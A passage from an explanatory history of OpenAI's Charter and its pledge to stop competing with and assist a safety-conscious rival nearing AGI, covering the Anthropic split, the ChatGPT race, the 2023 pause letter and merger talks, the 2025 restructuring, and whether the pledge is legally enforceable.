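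In an earlier interview, in 2023, he said the group had shared two beliefs at OpenAI. They thought that models would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power, but that this was not enough and developers also had to work on giving models the right values. Someone with both beliefs has a reason to build large models to study their safety, which is close to what OpenAI had written in the Charter about technical leadership.

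These explanations are compatible with his anger in 2019. The veto could have persuaded him that he would not get his way at OpenAI, even if it did not directly cause him to leave more than a year later. He also had a reason in 2024 to play down Microsoft's role, because by then Anthropic had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

In *Empire of AI*, Hao accepts that the founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety, but argues that the split was also about power. In her view, Amodei wanted more control over AI so he could develop it according to his own values, and Anthropic later pursued scale much as OpenAI did. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) argues that both companies' founding principles are giving way to "an arms race for market share".

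The timing partly supports this criticism. Manheim, in *How OpenAI - and Sam Altman - Fumbled the Biggest Tech Lead in History*, argues that through 2021 OpenAI effectively had large language models, and the knowledge needed to build them, to itself. That is somewhat exaggerated, because other groups quickly replicated GPT-2. But GPT-3 was far harder to copy, and several of the people who had built it now worked for Anthropic.

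The 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough idea of what another team could do. In the case where no one knows anyone's skill, each team chooses a safety level of

*s* = 1/(*ne*),

where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is their enmity. With an enmity of 1, adding a third team to the original two raises the chance of disaster from 50 to about 67 percent. For three teams to be no more dangerous than two, everyone's enmity would have to fall from 1 to two-thirds.

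Perhaps a careful newcomer could bring that about, if the other laboratories minded losing to it less than losing to each other. The accusations of a coup do not suggest that OpenAI's leaders felt that way about Anthropic. But the model cannot represent Amodei's main argument, because its teams have no way to raise each other's standards. It also treats a new team as an addition to the race, whereas Anthropic began by taking experienced people out of OpenAI. The departures may well have slowed OpenAI for a while, though the effect would have faded as both companies hired.

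Altman had argued for founding OpenAI in 2015 on the grounds that someone other than Google should build AI first. Amodei's reasons for founding Anthropic were similar, with OpenAI in Google's place. Neither promise discouraged founding another lab. Under the Asilomar principle, teams should cooperate on safety, but it does not cover whether new teams should form. The stop-and-assist clause bound only OpenAI. The former employees who had supported it took on no such duty when they left, and Anthropic announced no equivalent pledge.

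OpenAI also lost the clause's strongest known defender in the departures. Employees had changed the company's plans before by talking of quitting, but those who left no longer had that leverage. Tech Brew, in its account of the New Yorker investigation, reported that by 2026 insiders were saying the Charter no longer guided OpenAI's behaviour.

OpenAI kept raising money after the Amodeis left. In February 2021, during talks about further investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed the deal in March for up to $2 billion, about 16 times the funding Anthropic announced two months later. They did not disclose the deal until January 2023. Anthropic was probably the rival with the best claim to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", but it had only just begun and was nowhere near AGI, so the clause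 did not require OpenAI to help it.

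## ChatGPT, the pause letter and the proposed merger with Anthropic, 2022 to 2023

By late 2022 Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI heard about it. Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, according to four people interviewed for Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, on 30 November.

### Thirteen days in November

Picciano (2023), in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, reproduced a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that gives much the same account without naming the rival. OpenAI had spent the year preparing a much better model, GPT-4, and planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November its executives changed their minds, partly because some feared that other companies would upstage them by launching chatbots first. They also wanted public feedback to improve GPT-4.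 Staff updated an unreleased chatbot based on an enhanced version of GPT-3 and launched it 13 days later.

OpenAI was plainly racing, but whether it cut corners on safety is less clear. It rushed out an older model and kept testing GPT-4 until March. Neither account describes a safety test that OpenAI skipped, although users soon found ways around some of ChatGPT's safety features. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who was then on OpenAI's board, said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors learned of the launch from Twitter. If so, the people with the most authority to apply the Charter had no chance to do so before the launch.

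OpenAI's leaders do not seem to have expected much reaction from competitors. A chatbot Meta released months earlier had flopped, and some OpenAI employees thought one built on a two-year-old model might seem boring. On the eve of the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times investigation quoted by New Savanna (2023). More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days. OpenAI had chosen its launch date with an eye to what rivals might do to it, but apparently did not consider what ChatGPT would push them to do.

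Anthropic may not have been about to launch anything. In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published a paper on how AI companies can show they are serious about safety by making sacrifices. Their example was Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. They contrasted this with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

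If they were right, OpenAI hurried to beat a rival that was deliberately waiting. In the Stag Hunt, OpenAI would be a laboratory that set *p* too low. Anthropic's restraint was the kind of costly signal that ought to raise *p*, but only if OpenAI knew about it, and OpenAI heard instead that Anthropic had a chatbot. Anthropic could have explained its plans, though antitrust lawyers tell competitors not to discuss release dates.

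### Code red

Google already had similar technology but, like other big companies, had moved slowly for fear of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal mayhem, according to the investigation in New Savanna. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended" the work of several groups. ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reports that Google reassigned people from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. The company called the situation a "code red". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*, it wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users. Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023.

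The move of trust-and-safety staff is worrying but ambiguous. They may have joined the product teams to make the new products safer, or dropped their usual checks to help the company ship faster.

On 7 February 2023, soon after reaching a $10 billion deal with OpenAI, Microsoft unveiled a version of Bing that ran on an OpenAI model more powerful than ChatGPT's. "A race starts today," Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella said at the launch, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft reveals new search engine and browser with AI copilot*. Bass (2023) wrote that Microsoft aimed to gain ground on Google by being first with conversational answers. Three days later, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (Bove, 2023) quoted him as saying of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

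The evidence of corner-cutting is better for Microsoft than for Google. Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, according to passages of Farrow and Marantz's investigation that thezvi quotes. Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's directors during many hours of briefing, and one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard of it from an employee as she left the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". The passages do not establish that Microsoft skipped the review to beat Google.

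The New York Times reporters drew on interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers and concluded that companies had "shunted" safety worries aside rather than ignored them. Sarah Myers West, who runs a policy research group, called the competition "a race to the bottom" in AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. The Asilomar race-avoidance principle was written for this situation, but nobody in these accounts proposed that the companies cooperate on safety before launching. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause did not apply, because a company had only released a popular chatbot and no one was close to AGI.

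### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

In February 2023, the same month as the Bing launch, OpenAI published the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. It cited the clause ("We have a clause in our Charter") as one of three parts of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome, along with the cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI was still telling the public, almost five years after it published the Charter, that the clause affected its behaviour.

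OpenAI did not mention Microsoft's power to block a merger. It also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", while the Charter's test was whether a system could outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system could pass the Charter's test and still be worse than people at many things. If OpenAI had applied the newer definition to the clause, a rival would probably have had to make more progress before OpenAI owed it any help.

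In the essay, OpenAI also named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of the harms that could lead it to change its plans for releasing models continuously. It expected that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and wrote that at some point it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. These ideas are in one respect more practical than stepping aside, since everyone would slow down together and no one would have to pick a winner. But OpenAI left the timing open ("at some point"), and it had helped to speed up the race three months earlier.

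### Six months

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar conference, issued an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In it, the Institute quoted OpenAI's sentence about independent review and limits on computing power, which gave no date for either, and answered, "We agree. That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, while other AI research could continue.

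The Institute's letter described laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", but it quoted Asilomar's principle 20, on planning, rather than principle 5. It still filled the biggest gaps in principle 5 by proposing shared protocols, which would have given the laboratories an agreed standard, and verification, so that each had a reason to believe the others had stopped.

*The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024) reports that more than 30,000 people signed within a year. Those who had endorsed the Asilomar principles were split. Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. LeCun publicly disagreed with the letter's premise. Hassabis did not sign, and neither did Altman or Amodei, who had both been at Asilomar. These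 three headed the laboratories best placed to pause. Musk's support was less straightforward than it looked, because he had founded a new AI company, xAI, in the same month the letter was published.

A common objection was that a pause would let other countries catch up. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter*, the Institute replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody "wins" by building a system they may be unable to control. The first reply is reasonable, but it would not reassure a laboratory only weeks ahead of its competitors. The second depends on how dangerous the next model would be, and few people at the laboratories seem to have thought that a somewhat better GPT-4 would escape human control.

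Altman responded to the letter in April, by video link to an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed that developers should move cautiously and be increasingly rigorous about safety, but said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

If that was true, OpenAI was doing roughly what the letter asked, at least for a while. But it had not committed to continue, outsiders could not verify the remark, and it was still building on GPT-4, so a rival could not safely slow down in response.

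No general pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April Google combined its two main AI laboratories under Hassabis, and in May it announced that it was training Gemini, a new model to succeed its existing ones.

### A weekend in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever had sent three fellow directors secret memos alleging that Altman had misled executives and the board, including about safety procedures. The memos were based on some 70 pages of messages and personnel documents. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever had become convinced that OpenAI was nearing AGI, and told another director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button".

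The directors needed a new chief executive and approached Amodei about taking the job and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* first reported this, citing one person with direct knowledge who described the merger as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to take the job. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) cited two people who said that Amodei had declined both offers. He turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. According to The Information's newsletter *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, the board had by then approached at least three other executives. One of them, Emmett Shear, became interim chief executive.

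Two years later the public learned more from Sutskever's sworn deposition in Musk's lawsuit. He testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to The Information's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks*, and that the deal might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever did not want the merger, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and "at the very least, none were unsupportive", in passages quoted in *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025). He named Toner as the most supportive. She disputed his account of her role as soon as the deposition came out, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

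These accounts are fairly consistent, since Anthropic could have been excited on Saturday and declined by Monday. Reporting at the time and a participant's testimony under oath are strong evidence that the two sides discussed a merger. The evidence about who proposed it and how seriously anyone took it is much weaker.

Neither the reports nor the quoted testimony mentions anyone citing the stop-and-assist clause. The nearest thing is an open letter from that week, in which employees wrote that the board had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible reading of the Charter's mission statement, but a director can believe it without thinking the company has a duty to help a particular rival.

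Most of the clause's conditions were not met:

| What the clause required | The position in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| A rival close to building AGI | Not met. Anthropic was two years old and sold a chatbot. |
| The rival gets there before OpenAI | Not met. OpenAI was ahead, and Sutskever thought OpenAI itself was getting close. |
| The rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious | Arguably met. The directors were willing to let Amodei run OpenAI. |
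| OpenAI stops competing and starts assisting | Not done, though a merger would have ended the competition between the two. |

The board was therefore not applying the clause, and refusing to merge would not have breached it. But the directors were prepared to discuss combining with a rival while OpenAI was ahead, which is more than the clause asked of them and counts against the idea that no board would consider it. However, they did so during a leadership crisis, and part of Anthropic's appeal was that a merger would give OpenAI a new chief executive.

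Toner's part in the talks raises a problem with the "value-aligned" condition. Critics point to her connections with Anthropic, including a past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. They also cite the October paper in which she praised Anthropic, which Sutskever called "a strange thing for her to do". The suspicion is understandable, but people who know a rival well enough to vouch for its values often have friends there, and a board that knew no one at Anthropic would have had little basis for trusting it.

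### Why the merger talks failed

According to Sutskever, the talks ended over "practical obstacles" that Anthropic raised. The published excerpts do not specify them. The Marketing AI Institute thinks they probably involved both companies' agreements with investors, which is plausible. Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered any merger, and Amodei had objected to that provision. Amazon and Google had both agreed that autumn to invest heavily in Anthropic. Nadella would have had to approve a merger between OpenAI, which Microsoft was using to compete with Google, and a company that Google partly owned. Competition authorities would probably also have wanted to examine it.

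OpenAI's staff were an even bigger problem, because the board could not make its researchers go along with a decision to assist a rival. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed the open letter, threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. If they had left, OpenAI could still have given Anthropic its models and contracts, but most of the people who knew how to improve the models would have been working for Microsoft, a third competitor.

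Altman returned less than five days after his dismissal. Of the directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats and only Adam D'Angelo remained. The two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, joined after close conversations with Altman, according to Farrow and Marantz. If a rival had met the clause's conditions the following year, a board that Altman had helped to choose would have decided whether OpenAI should step aside.

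### From rivals' models to their own

In 2023 laboratories began making different promises about their own models. In September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would pause if a model's measured abilities became dangerous before the company had adequate safeguards. In December OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which limited the release and development of models based on their scores for particular risks. Both companies later revised these policies.

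A laboratory can test its own model far more easily than it can judge a competitor's unfinished one, so these promises avoid the hardest questions in the stop-and-assist clause. But they do less to address the race, because a laboratory that pauses under its own policy while others continue is in the same position as the careful laboratory in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A measurable promise is also easier to check, at least for insiders. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that the team received between 1 and 2 percent, according to thezvi. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

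## Whether the Charter could be enforced in law, 2019 to 2026

Leike could complain about the missing computing power, but he had no obvious way to make OpenAI supply it. The Charter looked easier to enforce, because OpenAI wrote it into agreements with its investors and staff from 2019, and campaigners later told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that those offices could enforce it. The campaigners' case was reasonable for the Charter as a whole but much weaker for the stop-and-assist clause.

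### A certificate, a policy and a set of contracts

The nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and its directors must follow its certificate of incorporation. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign Not For Private Gain, quotes the key restriction, that the nonprofit does not exist for "the private gain of any person". (The campaign's signatories include Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018.) The directors must therefore use the nonprofit's money and property for its charitable purpose of making sure that AGI benefits humanity, which is too broad to specify what they should do about a rival.

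The Charter is a published policy that OpenAI introduced as a description of "the principles we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". No outsider signed it or gave anything in return for it, so on its own it is closer to a company's statement of values than to a contract.

The for-profit company's agreements gave the Charter some legal weight. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that the new company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, and that OpenAI was committed to its mission "legally and personally". A fiduciary is someone who must put another's interests first, as a trustee does. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) opens with similar wording. It covers a company through which staff held a share of OpenAI's profits. Under the agreement, the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles takes precedence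 over "any obligation to generate a profit".

This wording mainly protected OpenAI from lawsuits by its investors. If OpenAI had stopped competing with DeepMind and the investors had lost their money, they would have struggled to sue, because they had agreed in advance that this could happen. That protection was important because directors who fear a lawsuit are less likely to stop competing. But the investors had no reason to use the same wording to force OpenAI to stop, since they would lose the most if it did.

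### Who could have gone to court

Charities have no owners, so American states have their attorneys general supervise them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets there.

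Not For Private Gain (2025) explained in a May letter that the attorneys general could police the for-profit company's decisions because they could police those of the nonprofit's board. The board had full control of the company's management, and the company had agreed by contract to put the mission and the Charter first.

The argument is sound, but each step depends on the board's judgment. Suppose that in 2024 a careful rival had appeared to have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI's directors had voted to keep competing. They could have replied that they doubted the forecast or the rival's values, or that OpenAI had to stay on the cutting edge. Courts usually defer to directors who decide honestly and carefully. An attorney general would have needed to show that the directors had betrayed the charity, which is much harder than showing that they had interpreted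 one sentence of the Charter loosely.

Donors can sometimes sue over gifts they made on particular terms, and Musk tried this. California also lets a private person sue in the attorney general's name, as a "relator", but in April 2025 the state turned down Musk's application to do so, as OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) notes.

Employees had signed the company agreements, but they risked a lot by suing. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI could make members who left their jobs withdraw from Aestas. If they did not then sign a general release of claims within 60 days, they lost all their units. Someone who resigned because OpenAI had broken a promise might therefore have had to give up either their equity or their right to sue.

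Members of the public could not sue because the attorney general acts for them. Otherwise, anyone in the world could take the charity to court. A rival laboratory such as DeepMind could not have obtained a court order for help from OpenAI's engineers either, even with a good forecast that it would soon build AGI. It had no contract with OpenAI and had paid nothing for the pledge, and courts are reluctant to enforce a promise whose terms the parties still have to negotiate.

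This limits what OpenAI could have meant by the Charter's statement that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary normally owes a duty to a person or organisation that can enforce it, but humanity as a whole cannot go to court, and its members disagree about what would be good for them. The statement can mean that the nonprofit's directors must put a public purpose ahead of anyone's financial interests, and that an attorney general can hold them to it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI comes close to this, since it describes the board's duties as owed to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The statement cannot mean that every person has a claim against OpenAI, or that the directors must do more than try, loyally and carefully, to find the course that is best for humanity.

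### Twelve former employees

The Charter was more useful for hiring. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked a federal court to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees in support of Musk's lawsuit. They had worked at the company between 2018 and 2024, most of them on safety or policy. One was Jacob Hilton, who had recalled that OpenAI ignored it when Microsoft skipped a safety review.

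According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, the former employees' brief described the nonprofit's control as a key recruiting tool, especially for people worried about AI safety. Some recruits turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. The brief also addressed the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI was then planning to hand control to a new for-profit corporation, and the former employees argued that it could "no longer credibly commit" to stopping and assisting, because shareholders would want it to race ahead and perhaps cut corners.

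Todor Markov, one of the twelve, went further in his own declaration. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that he had come to think OpenAI used the Charter as "a smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff while "providing no real check on OpenAI's growth". Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

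Markov's declaration is hard to reconcile with the brief, because if the Charter had never been a real check, the restructuring could not remove one. Perhaps the best way to reconcile them is that the old structure made it possible to keep the promise, but Markov doubted that Altman had ever meant to. The twelve are good witnesses on recruitment, because they were describing why they and their colleagues took the job.

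OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere". A month later, OpenAI defended itself in a letter to California's attorney general by quoting the brief's praise for the 2019 structure as a "fundamental safeguard", written by the former employees. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, finding that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

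### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Two claims against them reached the jury: that they had diverted assets given for a charitable purpose (breach of charitable trust) and that they had unfairly profited (unjust enrichment). Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

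The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the case, and they found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans by 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it that day and dismissed the claims as untimely. According to Michigan Public (2026), she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested an appeal might be difficult, according to Fortune (2026).

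OpenAI won, but the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and the verdict contains no ruling on the Charter or the stop-and-assist clause.

A victory for Musk might not have settled the Charter's status either. His case rested on what OpenAI's founders had promised him when he was funding a nonprofit, and OpenAI published the Charter after he left the board. The time limit that defeated him would matter less in a case about the clause, because OpenAI could not break the clause until a qualifying rival came close to AGI, but it would be hard to find someone with the right to sue.

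### The bargain of October 2025

The attorneys general obtained much more from OpenAI than Musk did. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced that a public benefit corporation would run its business, while the nonprofit pursued charitable work in fields such as health care and education. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance that purpose against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects. Only significant shareholders can sue to enforce the purpose, and according to Not For Private Gain in May 2025, no reported case in more than a decade showed any of them doing so.

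That month, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still wanted to drop the limits on investors' returns, explaining that its old structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but "doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies". The stop-and-assist clause had rested on a similar assumption, that the race would have few laboratories and a visible leader, but OpenAI did not draw any conclusion about the clause.

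OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure with the new one, and the most important changes for the Charter are these:

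| | 2019 to October 2025 | After the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| What ranks above profit | The mission and the Charter's principles | The mission, but only on safety and security issues |
| What the nonprofit controls | The company's management | Who the directors are, and safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI if OpenAI builds it | The nonprofit | The company, subject to the nonprofit's remaining powers |
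| Limits on investors' returns | Yes | No |

Under the new terms, directors deciding safety and security questions may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they balance the two. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, if only for five days. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, therefore went too far when he called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Musk's trial later produced better evidence of control. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance,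 according to Not For Private Gain (2026). He did not give the reasons. Still, a body with a legal duty to the mission had made OpenAI wait, and nobody has shown that the stop-and-assist clause has had the same effect.

Weissman's worry is more convincing about stepping aside for a rival. All the Foundation's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board when the restructuring closed. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only the nonprofit, but it had not named one by September 2026. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The company was worth about $500 billion, since 26 percent of it was worth $130 billion. A tenfold rise would take it to $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same, and it would be unlikely to reach that value if it had stopped competing. However, the old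 nonprofit also had a financial reason to want OpenAI to win, because it was due all profits above the investors' limits.

### "Safely" on the tax return

While the restructuring was under way, OpenAI also shortened the mission statement on the nonprofit's tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compares the returns for 2016 to 2024 and explains that the tax authorities can use this statement to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. In 2018, the year OpenAI promised in the Charter to cooperate with other institutions, it deleted a passage about building AI "as part of a larger community" and openly sharing its plans. The 2022 statement referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and to being free of any need to make money. The 2024 return, published in November 2025, kept only the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

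*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofits at Tufts University, who argues that without an explicit reference to safety in the mission "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". His concern is reasonable, because directors who may consider only the mission on safety issues will look to its wording. But the short version is the same mission that appeared in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The attorneys general also tied the company to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and a new sentence on a tax return does not change that certificate. None of the versions of the mission statement mentioned helping a rival.

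### Was the clause enforceable?

Delaware's 2025 terms require the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. An attorney in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". California's version is weaker, stating that the company "will publish" the Charter, which the California memorandum describes as setting out the principles the company "will use". Neither that memorandum nor Delaware's announcement of its terms mentions the stop-and-assist clause by name.

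In its November 2025 comparison, Not For Private Gain answered "Yes" to whether the commitment had survived, "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter". But the campaigners also wrote that the clause would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to legally bind OpenAI to stop, and it was not there. OpenAI had repeated its promise to two state governments, which was more than it had done before, but it had not made the promise a rule of the company.

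California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. If OpenAI took the Charter off its website, he would have a straightforward complaint. If OpenAI refused to assist a rival, he would have to argue that a company that "will use" a set of principles must carry out each of them. OpenAI could answer that staying on the cutting edge is also one of those principles. A rival laboratory could not sue, because only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the memorandum.

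The memorandum's wording leaves OpenAI other ways to avoid the Charter's commitments. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or a change of control, but the notice requirement does not mention rewriting the Charter. The memorandum also refers to the Charter "as published" at a particular page of OpenAI's website, which could mean the text of October 2025 or whatever OpenAI puts on the page later. A full merger with a rival could count as a change of control, which would require both notice and the nonprofit's approval.

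Much also depends on whether stepping aside for a rival is a "safety and security" issue. If it is, directors must ignore shareholders' losses, and the case for keeping the promise is much stronger than it would be in an ordinary company. The clause appears under the Charter's heading on long-term safety, which is a good argument that it is such an issue. But OpenAI could call whether to compete a business decision, and then shareholders' interests would count. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not published its interpretation of "safety and security".

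The legal case for enforcing the Charter was stronger before the restructuring, when the Charter ranked above profit on every subject and the nonprofit managed the whole company. Even then, only an attorney general had a realistic route to court, and would have had to ask a judge to overrule the board on what "value-aligned" and "close to building AGI" meant. In the same September review, the campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it was still committed to stopping and assisting, and to describe what it had done to prepare.

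## Calls to invoke the clause, and new principles that omit it, 2025 and 2026

The bolder argument that the Charter already required OpenAI to give up the race had appeared in March 2026, six months before the campaigners asked OpenAI whether it still stood by the clause. According to this argument, Altman's increasingly early forecasts of AGI suggested that the two-year window in the Charter's example had opened. Rivals' models also ranked above OpenAI's on a public chatbot leaderboard. Anthropic and Google could both plausibly count as value-aligned, safety-conscious projects, so on this view OpenAI ought to stop competing and help one of them.

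The argument is awkward for OpenAI because the company wrote the pledge and its chief executive made the forecasts. But every step has problems, and the step about the ranking is the weakest.

### Forecasts and chatbot rankings

Altman's forecasts are doubtful evidence of when AGI will arrive, because a chief executive who is raising money has a reason to say it is near. But OpenAI could hardly give that as a reason for not invoking the clause, since it would have to tell people not to believe its own chief executive's forecasts.

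A bigger difficulty is that a forecast for the whole field is not a forecast for any one laboratory. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and four laboratories are level. If their chances are independent, each laboratory's chance *q* satisfies

1 − (1 − *q*)⁴ = 0.7,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.26, far short of the Charter's "better-than-even". The chance that somebody succeeds would have to reach about 94 percent before any one of the four had even odds. If the laboratories all succeed or fail together, however, each has a 70 percent chance and every rival meets the example trigger. Laboratories use similar methods, so the second case is probably closer to the truth, and this step of the argument is respectable.

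It also looks better in hindsight. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, said he believed the company had reached AGI. If he is right, OpenAI was about six months from AGI in March, well within the two-year window.

The ranking is much poorer evidence. On a typical chat ranking, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Many rankings turn the votes into ratings with a formula from chess, in which a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of votes equal to

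1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 20-point lead means voters prefer the leading model's answer about 53 percent of the time, and a 50-point lead means about 57 percent. A model can gain such a lead by giving clearer or more pleasant answers. Voters judge single answers to their own questions, while the Charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that can do most jobs.

A public ranking also leaves out models that laboratories have not released. Five days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anyone who judged OpenAI by its public models that week would have underestimated its progress. The same could be true of Anthropic or Google, so a ranking might just as easily understate a rival's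 lead as show one that does not exist.

If "before we do" is read as loosely as possible, the March argument could succeed without any ranking. If the phrase means that the rival has to be ahead, the argument needs good evidence of a lead, and a few points on a chat ranking are not enough. Even a reader who accepts every step would have two candidates for OpenAI to help and no rule for choosing between them.

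### Is Anthropic or Google the more careful?

When OpenAI wrote the Charter, nobody published regular comparisons of how safety-conscious the laboratories were. Outsiders now publish them, but the results depend on what they measure.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, has experts grade companies on their safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer edition, published in July, was still the latest in early December. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for severe AI failures, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. A score of 4 is an A and 2 is a C.

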